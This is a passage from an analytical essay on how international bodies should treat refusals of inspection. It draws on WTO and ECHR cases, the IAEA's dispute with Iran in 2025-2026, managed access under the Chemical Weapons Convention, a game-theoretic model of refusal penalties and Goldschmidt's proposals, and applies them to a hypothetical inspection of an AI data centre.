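The World Trade Organization dealt with a similar refusal 50 years later. Brazil complained that Canada was illegally subsidizing its regional aircraft industry. Brazil suspected that a Canadian export-credit agency had financed a deal with an airline group called ASA on better than commercial terms. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for the terms, but Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made a basic case and that the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate.

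The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses in its 1999 ruling. A government cannot withhold information on the ground that there is no basic case against it, because the panel may need that information to decide whether there is one. Canada's complaint about the secrecy rules was hard to believe because it had drafted most of them itself and then asked for the same rules on appeal. The Appellate Body also held that governments have a duty to answer a panel's questions, since otherwise any government could block a case by staying silent.

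The Appellate Body described an adverse inference as an ordinary part of finding facts, not a punishment for withholding information. A panel may draw one if it reasonably follows from all the facts, including the refusal. In Canada's case, the Appellate Body said that it "might well have" inferred that the missing information was damaging, but it did not think the panel had abused its discretion by declining to do so. The ruling established a strong power to draw adverse inferences, but Canada won the point without supplying the information. The Appellate Body told Brazil that it could bring another complaint.

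Written rules can make this outcome less likely. Under the WTO agreement, a panel in a related class of subsidy disputes "should" draw adverse inferences when a party does not cooperate. The panel must first take advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the party tried to meet them. This is a useful safeguard because officials can also be too quick to find a lack of cooperation. Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada* reported on a WTO panel that faulted the United States for this. When American investigators came across alleged subsidies that foreign firms had not disclosed, they accused the firms of not cooperating and raised the duties on their goods.

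The European Court of Human Rights can treat a refusal as a violation in its own right. Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to provide all necessary facilities for the court's investigations. In *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), relatives of Polish prisoners murdered by the Soviet police in 1940 complained about Russia's investigation of the killings. Russia refused to give the court a classified decision that had closed the investigation. The judges unanimously found that this refusal breached Article 38, but the breach did not decide the relatives' other complaints, which the judges did not uphold.

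### Five conditions, applied to a data centre

These rulings suggest five conditions for an adverse inference:

- The evidence exists.
- The party controls it.
- The inspecting body asked for it properly.
- The party gave no good reason for withholding it.
- The inference fits the rest of the record.

Suppose a treaty forbids AI training runs above a certain size and lets inspectors examine data centres. Training builds a new model by running thousands of chips together for weeks. A state has declared that one of its data centres only runs finished chatbots for customers. Customers use the chatbots less at night, so the centre's electricity use should fall then too. A meter at the local substation shows steady, nearly maximum use for 40 days. The inspecting body asks for the centre's job logs, which record what task each chip worked on and for how long. The state refuses.

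The logs have to exist when the inspecting body asks for them. An operator would normally keep some, if only to bill customers and trace faults, and the treaty could require it to keep them for a year. If the operator had overwritten them on a routine schedule before then, the inspecting body could criticize its record-keeping but infer little else. If the operator erased them after the request arrived, the inference would be stronger than after a plain refusal.

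The state must also be able to produce the requested records. Suppose the owner of the building has leased the hall to a foreign company that encrypts its records. The owner can let inspectors in but cannot read the logs, so the inspecting body should also approach the tenant and its government. But a state in this position needs to say that it cannot produce the records. The WTO's Appellate Body thought it safe to assume that Canada had the information about the ASA deal, because Canada had never indicated otherwise.

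A proper request names the hall, the records and the dates, and stays within what the treaty allows. A request for the logs from those 40 days would be proper. A demand for a full copy of every model on the site would be improper, and refusing it would not be a sign of guilt, because the copies would expose the operator's most valuable property to settle a question about the size of one training run.

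Now suppose the state says that the logs contain the names of hospitals that use the service. This is a fair reason to withhold the names, but not the rest of the logs. The inspecting body offers managed access, under which its staff would read the logs on site with the names masked. If the state accepts, the problem is solved. If it rejects the offer and suggests nothing else, its explanation looks much weaker. The Corfu Channel case gives inspecting bodies good reason to test a claim of secrecy this way before accepting it.

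The inference must also fit the other evidence. Steady electricity use is consistent with a large training run. If the meter had shown that the centre was half idle, the refusal would be odd, but it could hardly mean that the operator was using every chip to train a model. The inspecting body should consider lawful explanations for the steady use, such as a scientific calculation running day and night.

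If all five conditions hold, the inspecting body can reasonably infer that the logs would have shown a large training run. It cannot infer that the state plans to use the model as a weapon, because the logs would not have shown whether it does. How much weight the refusal should add to the evidence from the meter depends on how much more often violators refuse than compliant parties do. Depending on how much certainty the treaty requires, the inference might support a finding of violation or only justify a demand to enter the hall and interview the staff.

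### A presumption that the defendant can rebut

Lawmakers can spare judges some of this weighing by telling them what to presume. The European Union's 1985 Product Liability Directive required an injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 10 of its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when the law requires it to. The defendant may rebut the presumption.

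The directive includes most of the five conditions. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant has to disclose only relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account. The main difference is in the last condition. A judge drawing an adverse inference has to ask whether it fits the rest of the record, whereas under the directive the defendant has to show that it doesn't.

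The presumption also does not decide the whole case. The claimant must still prove the damage and the causal link, although further presumptions in Article 10 can help with the link. The presumption is not a fine either, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines for some failures to supply information.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so courts have not applied it yet. Its design would be useful in an inspection agreement, where a council could presume a violation only after a plausible suspicion, a specific request and an offer to protect secrets. Enforcement would be harder to copy, because a court can order a company to pay damages but a council of states often has no such power over a government.

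### Delay and politics

Critics of case-by-case weighing object that it is slow and that the refusing party benefits from the delay. The mines in the Corfu Channel exploded in October 1946, and the Court gave its judgment in April 1949. At a data centre, someone could delete the logs in minutes, while an argument over whether the operator had good reasons to withhold them might last for months. An uncertain outcome also encourages parties to risk refusing. Shawcross expected Britain's refusal to cause "grave suspicion", but his government judged that suspicion would harm it less than disclosure would.

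Politics can also distort how a refusal is weighed. Council members may excuse an ally's refusal and condemn a rival's. Carty recounts that Britain first tried to have the Security Council condemn Albania, and took Albania to court only after the Soviet Union vetoed the attempt. The United States also had difficulty judging impartially. SIPRI's chapter quotes a senator who insisted that no foreigners could overrule American scientists on the location of a suspected nuclear test. If the Russians then refused entry for any reason, he thought it would be about time to abandon the treaty.

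Supporters of weighing can reply that a presumption doesn't avoid these problems, because someone still has to decide whether the request was proper and whether the excuse was good, and governments can argue about both. Even in the North Korean case, the IAEA Board took 16 days to endorse the formal request.

Better procedures could also make weighing a refusal faster and fairer. SIPRI's chapter suggests that an impartial commission should review a challenge before a state formally makes it, which would discourage frivolous requests and give a later refusal more weight. The WTO's Appellate Body advised panels to warn governments during a case that silence may count against them. An agreement could set a deadline for giving reasons and treat each unexplained extension as further evidence.

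These measures deal with delay better than with politics, because a neutral commission can report that a refusal is suspicious, but governments still decide how to respond. They also help only while there is evidence left to protect. If an operator can erase its job logs in an afternoon, even 16 days would be too long unless the agreement also required the operator to store copies where it cannot reach them before any dispute began.

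## The view that refusal can be justified

A council may infer nothing from a refusal and still hold that the party broke its duty to admit inspectors. A refusing government usually argues that it had a good reason, so it neither broke that duty nor deserves suspicion, and should face no consequences. Iran has argued this since June 2025, and has a better claim than most because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants.

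### What inspectors learn by accident

An inspector looking for one thing in a building also sees whatever else is there. At a chemical plant, that may be a process that took a firm ten years to develop, and at a military base, it may be the layout of the air defences. Inspectors could also share what they see with their home governments. American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, so a state that suspects inspectors of spying isn't necessarily inventing an excuse.

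Inspections can also help an attacker choose targets. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to report on Iran's uranium stockpile, "including the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels", and on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The agency needs this information to account for nuclear material, but anyone planning an air raid would need it too. The Board's members include the United States, which had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that June.

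The agency's confidential reports also leak. The Associated Press obtained the report of 13 November 2026, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. In Iran, Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) printed much of it in Persian.

A request can also come in bad faith. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing the next day. The timing gives Iran a reason to distrust the Board's later requests, though it does not prove that anyone sought the finding as cover for an attack.

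These dangers make a presumption of noncompliance less accurate. Suppose 20 states belong to a treaty and two of them cheat. In peacetime, both cheats and one honest state turn inspectors away, so two of the three refusals come from cheats. Now suppose all 20 come under threat of air attack, and half of the 18 honest states refuse too. Only two of the 11 refusals come from cheats, and a presumption of noncompliance would be wrong about the other nine. These figures are invented, but any danger that honest and dishonest states share makes a refusal less informative.

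### How inspectors lost access to Iran's plants

On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". In his reply the same day, Grossi said that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded plant (IAEA 2025). Much of the dispute since then comes from this exchange. Moving uranium to protect it from bombing is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot distinguish an undeclared move from a diversion to weapons.

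According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited both safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks as reasons for its July 2025 law suspending cooperation with the agency. Only the safety concerns bear on whether inspectors could work, though the complaint about the agency's silence may be fair.

The agreement that Grossi and Araghchi signed in Cairo that September showed the two sides could separate these issues. It set procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared plants and material, and Iran agreed to report on the condition of the damaged plants. Iran ended the agreement ten weeks later, on the day the Board adopted its November resolution demanding full access. Tabnak's *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران* (2026) published a note in which Iran's mission in Vienna blamed this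 on the confrontational approach of Britain, France and Germany. The resolution may have been provocative, but it did not make the plants more dangerous to inspect.

Iran was still admitting inspectors to plants that the bombs had missed. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited each of these plants at least once since the attacks, except for a power plant under construction at Karun, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. This contradicts a November JNS report that inspectors had been to Iran only once since the 2025 war. The visits also help Iran's case, since a government that simply wanted to end inspections would not have opened those plants.

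The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and Iran then reported attacks on the site of its Bushehr power plant four times, the last on 27 April. The IAEA saw damage in satellite images to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, according to its 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors nevertheless worked at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June with Iran's cooperation. Danger alone therefore does not explain which plants Iran has opened. Russia supplies the fuel at Bushehr, so an inspection there probably reveals little that Iran wants to protect.

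On 17 June that year, President Trump and President Pezeshkian of Iran signed a memorandum under which a final deal would decide what happened to the enriched uranium, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as one option. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and on 19 July Iran's deputy foreign minister announced countermeasures. According to Tabnak, the agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories but did not get in.

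The June 2025 strikes had missed both places. The agency wanted to know whether Iran was doing any work there related to separating plutonium from used fuel, which it had tried at the laboratories in the 1990s. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* reported that in June 2026 Reza Najafi, Iran's representative in Vienna, had claimed that Iran gave access to "all unaffected facilities". That was nearly true in February, but by the autumn Bushehr was the only plant Iran had opened to inspectors in months.

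### Whether the Board found a second breach

The Board's June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium at undeclared sites. It could not have covered access to the bombed plants, because the bombing happened after the finding. Accounts differ on whether the Board later made a separate finding about access.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) states that the IAEA board made a finding against Iran in June 2026 because Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed plants and had not updated its reports on nuclear material. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) also refers to a finding made that month. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions only the 2025 finding and describes access as a separate dispute.

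The resolution itself, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), supports Reuters' account. In June 2025 the Board "found" that Iran's failures constituted non-compliance. In the resolution, adopted in June 2026 by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, the Board "recalls" that they do and describes the same failures at the same undeclared sites. In the next paragraph it regrets Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance", including its failure to give the access needed to verify its declared uranium.

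The word "including" probably explains the confusion. It makes the lack of access part of Iran's existing non-compliance, but the Board did not newly decide that the lack of access was itself a breach. The sponsors read the text in much the same way. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the speech in which the four Western governments introduced the September referral, describes the June resolution as "recalling" the earlier finding.

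The Board made no separate finding that the closed plants were a breach, so it did not have to decide whether an attack can excuse a refusal like Iran's, and for how long. It did stress that Iran could not suspend or amend its safeguards agreement on its own. It also repeated that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing, which is true whoever is to blame.

The November 2025 resolution passed by 19 votes to three with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). It did not contain a new finding either, so the referral of 9 September 2026 still rested on the finding of June 2025. The sponsors called the referral mandatory under the agency's statute, although by their own account the Board had let five meetings pass without making it.

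After the vote, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that there had been no non-compliance, because what the Board called violations had resulted from the attacks. This cannot be true of the finding that the Board referred, because that finding came a day before the first attack. His argument is stronger on access, about which the Board had only expressed regret.

### Who caused the loss of access

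Najafi put Iran's position most sharply in November 2026, when he told the Board that Iran would "not accept being bombed on the one hand" while being asked on the other for detailed information about materials and sites. Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* also reported his answer to the charge that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where Iran's declared uranium was. He said that the attacks had caused this loss and that the agency was blaming the victim.

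The facts partly support him. When the bombing began, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the highly enriched uranium that the agency estimates Iran had. Iran was in a dispute with them over old traces at undeclared sites, but it was letting them measure the material that matters most today. Without the attacks, the inspectors would probably have kept measuring it for at least a while.

Other restrictions date from February 2021, so the 2025 bombing cannot explain them. Since then the agency has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges. That month Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants and ended the broader inspections it had allowed under an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol.

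In a note that Rudaw reported, Iran also pointed out that the agency had stopped work and withdrawn its inspectors because of the conditions. But the agency left during the bombing and has since asked to return, so the attacks may explain the inspectors' departure but not Iran's continued refusal to let them back in.

### Whether inspections could guide new attacks

Iran's better argument for keeping inspectors out is that the threat of attack has not ended. In the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck at American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a letter of 3 November, Iran cited threats by the US president to attack its nuclear plants again. In a speech summarized in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026), from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, Najafi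 asked whether attackers could use what inspectors found. He also noted that the United States was offering rewards for information about Iran's nuclear sites and scientists.

The four Western governments did not really address whether an inspector's findings would help the next attack, although one of them had carried out the previous attack. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reported that they repeated in November that no current technical reason prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return. Even if this is correct, it concerns conditions inside the plants.

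However, the targeting argument does not apply equally to all of Iran's sites. The attackers had already hit the large enrichment plants, so they knew where those were. Inspecting the ruins might help them by showing what had survived, but it would not reveal the plants' locations. The location of the Tehran Research Reactor is also known.

The argument is strongest for uranium that Iran may have moved. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the most highly enriched material remains at one site, according to The Straits Times, but it does not know how much survived in total. If Iran has hidden some elsewhere, an accurate declaration could tell an enemy where to strike. But that is also the uranium the agency most needs to find, since the original stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. If the need to keep its location secret justified a complete refusal,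 Iran could keep inspectors away from hidden material, which is exactly what safeguards exist to detect.

Danger to inspectors cannot excuse Iran's failure to report, because Iran can send the agency an inventory without admitting anybody to a damaged building. Fear of targeting might excuse it, because an inventory can guide an attack as well as a visit can. But Iran has provided no information about any declared plant except Bushehr, even those whose location and contents the agency knew well. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a UK Government speech from that June, makes the fair point that Iran's cooperation fell short "even considering the extenuating circumstances it faces".

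### Impossible, or too costly?

Najafi told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". International law recognizes this kind of excuse, called force majeure. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility apply it to events beyond a state's control that make it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Difficulty or expense is not enough, and the obligation resumes when the obstacle is gone.

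Iran's mission makes a broader claim in its Tabnak note, that a state may sometimes suspend safeguards. It argues that the safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime and that the records of the committee that drafted the IAEA's template support this view. The lack of wartime rules does little to settle the question, since the template's rule on unusual circumstances already requires the two sides to find another way for the agency to do its job.

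Grossi repeated in October that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Najafi said in November that Iran had a legal right to suspend its obligations but had not yet used it. His claim that Iran had not used the right is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

Iran's leaders have also made access part of a bargain. On 24 September Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not reach the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

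Fear of attack could explain why Iran ties access to the end of the war, since peace would reduce the danger, but it does not explain why Iran also ties access to its demands on the United States. If Iran would open the plants in return for a concession unrelated to safety, then inspections are possible now and Iran is withholding them as leverage. This may be a rational strategy for a weaker state at war, but it is different from claiming that inspections are impossible.

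### Why the Security Council was not expected to act

A council with real authority could decide whether Iran's excuse is good, order a form of access that reduces the risk, and penalize Iran if it still refused. But few observers expected the Security Council to do any of this after the September referral. Russia and China can veto its decisions, and both voted against the referral, as did Niger. On the day of the vote, Russia and China also joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association.

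The last time the Board reported Iran, in 2006, the Council first required Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with the agency. When Iran did not comply, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. It suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal. They returned in 2025 over the objections of Iran, Russia and China, but the referral itself added no penalty.

Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He said some saw it as a way to add legal pressure to the existing naval blockade and economic measures.

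The stalemate protects Iran from punishment, but it also means no impartial body will accept its excuse. Iran's reasons are left for Iran and its opponents to judge.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can reach any building in a member's territory, including a weapons laboratory that has nothing to do with chemicals. The inspected state cannot refuse, so Article IX and the convention's Verification Annex set out in advance how it may limit what inspectors see to protect secrets.

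Within 12 hours of the inspection team's arrival at its point of entry into the country, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The two sides may argue over the exact boundary, but the state must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival. They then negotiate how much the team may see.

Under managed access, the state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals, so that the results do not reveal a commercial recipe. It can also have the inspectors choose a number of buildings or rooms at random to inspect or, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into a particular area.

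A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. It must also try to show that whatever it covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The annex forbids a state from using these limits on access to conceal a violation.

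Suppose inspectors suspect that a hall at an air force laboratory holds nerve agent, but the hall also contains a secret radar. The commander can cover the radar and let the inspectors swab the floor beside it. They can then run a test that shows only whether nerve agent or its breakdown products are present, without learning how the radar works. If the commander rejects this arrangement and every substitute, the need to protect the radar no longer explains his refusal.

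The design is better at protecting secrets than at preventing delay. The total of 108 hours, or four and a half days, may be long enough to clean a small laboratory. A record of vehicles would reveal a lorry leaving with drums, but not somebody washing a bench. No state had tested the design when Ifft wrote, so the case for it rests mainly on its logic.

### The American national-security exception

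The convention includes no right to refuse an inspection, but Congress included one in the 1998 law that carries out the convention for the United States. Section 307 allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if the President determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States. The denial must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the President does not have to offer inspectors any other proof.

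The exception in section 307 lets a President stop a challenge inspection under American law, but doing so would put the United States in breach of the convention, which allows no reservations to its articles. International law also does not accept a domestic statute as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

One can defend the section as a power for emergencies. Managed access works when a secret can be covered, but there may be a few places where the presence of foreign inspectors would by itself reveal too much. A government might reasonably want its highest official to be able to stop such a visit and accept the consequences. However, the section is much broader than that. The President need only find that the inspection may cause harm, not that it would, and nobody outside the American government checks that judgment.

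Any other state could copy the wording. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations", which is close to the American standard. Iran had at least suffered an attack, whereas a President could use section 307 in peacetime. The United States has good grounds for saying that Iran's safeguards duties are "not optional", but its own law makes that argument harder to make to other states.

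### Reasons that a violator could also give

An excuse deserves more weight if a compliant party would need it and a violator could not use it as easily. By this standard, the need to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection justifies a different form of access. A compliant firm or military base can cover its equipment and still let inspectors answer their question. A violator cannot easily do this, because the answer would reveal the violation.

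Fear of targeting justifies some changes too. The agency could tell the Board how much uranium it had verified but share the locations with only a few staff, and Iran could use its existing right to object to particular inspectors. These steps would not remove the danger completely, because someone still has to learn where the uranium is. But Iran has not limited itself to seeking such protections. In October 2026, Grossi suggested to the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help, and said the agency was ready to consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security. Iran replied a week later that conditions for normal inspections did not exist.

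Physical danger justifies postponement. Nobody could reasonably have asked Iran to escort inspectors around Natanz while bombs were falling there, and rubble or damaged equipment might justify some further delay. The excuse should be specific about the site and the hazard, limited in time, and open to checking by inspectors or an outside expert. In the meantime the state can preserve evidence and send whatever records it safely can. If a refusal lasts "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed", as Iran put it in November, nobody else can tell when it will end.

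If the accused state suspects that a request was made in bad faith, somebody else should review it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council does this without the participation of the two states in dispute. If the accused state decided for itself, it could always find a hostile motive, because its rivals are the states most likely to request an inspection.

Any violator could justify refusing an inspection on national security grounds if the refusing party alone judged whether those grounds were valid. Any violator could also use as an excuse the inspecting body's failure to condemn someone else's wrongdoing, or a demand for unrelated concessions. A general threat of attack is a harder case. A state that is secretly building a weapon has more reason to fear an attack than a compliant state does, because discovery of the weapon might provoke one. If that fear justified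 refusal for as long as it lasted, a state with a more serious violation would have a stronger justification for refusing inspection.

If an attack never excused a refusal, a state could bomb a compliant rival and then accuse it of failing to show inspectors the ruins. One solution is to let a real danger excuse the denial of access for a time, without requiring other states to assume that nothing is wrong. The agency's report of November 2026 partly took this approach. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", according to an AFP report in Arab News, and proposed gradual steps for bringing inspectors back. But it gave no assurance that Iran's uranium was where it should be.

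## The view that refusal should carry a fixed penalty

A council can spend months judging a party's excuse for refusing inspectors, or deciding how suspicious the refusal is. A fixed, automatic penalty avoids both tasks because it applies to every refusal, whatever the inspectors would have found. If the penalty is severe enough, even a violator would rather let the inspectors in.

The idea dates from the start of nuclear diplomacy. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with penalties that governments would fix in advance for five kinds of offence. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) lists both illegal possession of a bomb and "willful interference with the activities of the Authority" among them. A government that obstructed inspectors could therefore have faced punishment even if nobody found a bomb. Baruch also wanted to stop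 any state from vetoing the penalties. Governments never adopted his plan.

### When a violator prefers to admit inspectors

Suppose inspectors ask to enter a site. Four quantities affect the decision of the party that controls it:

- V is the penalty if inspectors find a violation.
- p is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists.
- s is the cost of exposing unrelated secrets to the inspectors.
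- R is the penalty for refusing.

A compliant party loses s if it admits the inspectors and R if it refuses, so it admits them if R is greater than s. A violator that admits them also loses s, and it has a chance p of losing V as well. Its average loss is pV + s, so it admits inspectors only if

R > pV + s.

Suppose the penalty for a violation is 100, an inspection has a 60% chance of detecting one, and admitting inspectors places a burden equivalent to 10 on any party. If inspectors never accuse an innocent party and everyone expects to pay penalties in full, a compliant party will admit inspectors once the fixed penalty for refusal exceeds 10. A violator will refuse until it exceeds 70, the sum of the expected penalty of 60 and the burden of 10.

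| Penalty for refusal (R) | Compliant party | Violator | Extra cost of being a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | refuses, loses 5 | refuses, loses 5 | 0 |
| 40 | admits, loses 10 | refuses, loses 40 | 30 |
| 80 | admits, loses 10 | admits, loses 70 on average | 60 |

A violator can always refuse inspection, so it never has to lose more than R, the penalty for refusal. A small penalty for refusal therefore undermines a large penalty for cheating. At R = 5, the penalty of 100 for cheating deters nobody, because a violator and a compliant party lose the same amount.

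At R = 40 only violators refuse, so a council could safely infer a violation from a refusal. If it then added sanctions worth 35, the total penalty for refusing would be 75, and violators would do better to allow the inspection. But real parties differ in how much their secrets are worth, so refusal would rarely separate violators from compliant parties this cleanly. An air force laboratory with a secret worth 90 and no banned weapon would refuse even at R = 80.

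A presumption of noncompliance in effect sets R equal to V, because a party that refuses inspection faces the penalty for a proven violation. A violator will then admit inspectors only if V is greater than pV + s, which means that s must be less than (1 − p)V. In the example, this limit is 40. If s is 50, a violator loses 110 on average by admitting inspectors, so it will refuse and accept the full penalty of 100.

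Protecting secrets therefore lowers the penalty needed to get inspectors in. If managed access reduced s from 50 to 10, that penalty would fall from 110 to 70. Better inspections raise the penalty needed. If new instruments raised p to 0.95, a violator with secrets worth 10 would expect to lose 105 by admitting inspectors, so it would refuse even at R = V.

Game theorists have studied similar choices since the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a model by Maschler in which a violator pays a penalty if an inspection exposes it, but can escape exposure by making a side payment. The side payment corresponds to R. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes a later game in which the inspected party can violate the rules "legally" at an extra cost. Both models illustrate the danger that, if a fixed penalty is too low, a party will choose to cheat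 and accept the penalty.

The same field gives some support to fixing rules in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector with a limited number of visits and an inspected party that can count them. If the inspector commits to a randomized schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as visits remain. The result depends on the inspected party believing the commitment, which is harder to achieve among governments than in a model.

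### The price of delay

A violator that can clean up in a few days can stall instead of refusing outright. Suppose three days of stalling cut p from 0.6 to 0.3. The violator's expected penalty then falls from 60 to 30, so the penalty for delay must exceed 10 a day to make stalling unprofitable.

A flat daily charge works only if evidence disappears at a steady rate. Suppose instead that p falls from 0.6 to 0.4 on the first day and then by 0.05 on each of the next two. The total drop is the same, but delaying for the first day saves the violator 20. At a charge of 11 a day, the violator would stall for one day and then open the site. The charge would have to be more than 20 for the first day and could be much lower afterwards.

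A high penalty on the first day is hard on a compliant firm that needs time to cover its machines. The agreement could allow a free day if it also preserved the evidence, for example by having monitors seal the building as soon as the request arrived. A violator gains nothing by waiting if p stays at 0.6.

The parties also have to define when a delay starts and ends. In February 2003 the IAEA asked to see a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran declined at first, then in March showed inspectors part of the site but said it had no keys to one building. According to Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, Iran gave full access in May and allowed sampling in August, after considerable changes to the premises. A penalty that covered only the delay before inspectors first entered would have left out the five months from March to August.

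At another Iranian site, Lashkar Ab'ad, a penalty would have begun too late. The agency first mentioned the site to Iran in May 2003 and asked to visit in July, but Iran had dismantled and removed the equipment there in May. A state that learns of the inspectors' interest before the formal request can clean up the site without penalty, so inspectors have good reason to ask for access the first time they name a site.

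### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when the agency first visited Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, has made the most detailed proposal for consequences fixed in advance. He wanted the UN Security Council to adopt a "generic" resolution that named no country and set out the consequences for any state the IAEA found noncompliant. He says he first suggested it at a seminar in Brussels in March 2005. Goldschmidt's *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (January 2006) called for a binding resolution that would automatically authorize three steps.

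Goldschmidt changed the steps several times. *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (2007) proposed that a noncompliant state should immediately suspend sensitive work such as enriching uranium, though it could keep its nuclear power stations running. The UN Security Council would give inspectors extra powers if the IAEA asked for them. Other states could then supply nuclear material only if it would stay under safeguards even after the buyer left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

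In July 2008 he published a draft of the resolution, with a more gradual sequence:

- The Council would order the noncompliant state to give inspectors immediate access to places, people, documents and equipment.
- If the head of the IAEA could not report full cooperation within 60 days, the Council would order the state to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and related research.
- If the state still did not comply after another 60 days, the Council would order all countries to stop supplying it with military equipment.

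An annex, the Temporary Complementary Protocol, defined the wider access. The state would have to admit inspectors and answer their questions within 24 hours. Inspectors could record interviews, examine original documents, take photographs and bring their own interpreters. They could also visit military sites, under managed access. These powers would end once the IAEA concluded that the state's declarations were complete and that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

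A finding of noncompliance, rather than a refusal itself, triggers the whole sequence, but under Goldschmidt's rule a refusal can be enough for that finding. He argues in *Safeguards Noncompliance* that denying access is "by definition intentional". He would have the safeguards department treat a denial as noncompliance if the agency has a legal right to the access and the denial lasts more than a few days without a legitimate safety reason. In *Concrete Steps to Improve the Nonproliferation Regime* (2009), he urged the IAEA to find Iran noncompliant for keeping inspectors from checking the design of a reactor under construction. The second and third steps of his draft also, in effect, penalize a state for refusing the access that the Council ordered in the first.

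Wider access alone could backfire, because a higher p gives a violator more reason to refuse. The later steps therefore need to penalize refusal more heavily. Suspending enrichment would be a heavy loss for a state with a large program, and it would also limit the harm a hidden program could do while the doubt lasts. Losing foreign arms would hurt a state that imports them but have little effect on one that makes its own.

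The sequence was not fully automatic either. The draft says that the Council "shall forthwith adopt" a new resolution at each step, but its members would still have to vote for it. Goldschmidt acknowledged in 2007 that any permanent member could veto a resolution aimed at a particular state. He argued that the standing resolution would make the Council consider the matter without undue delay, which is a much weaker commitment than a penalty that takes effect by itself.

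Goldschmidt believed that a fixed penalty would have been enough to change Iran's course. The IAEA reported Iran's breaches in November 2003, when Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz. The Board did not send the case to the Security Council until February 2006, and the Council did not order Iran to stop enriching uranium until that December. Goldschmidt thinks many Board members feared sanctions, and that the Board would have reported Iran at once if its members had known that the only consequence would be a suspension.

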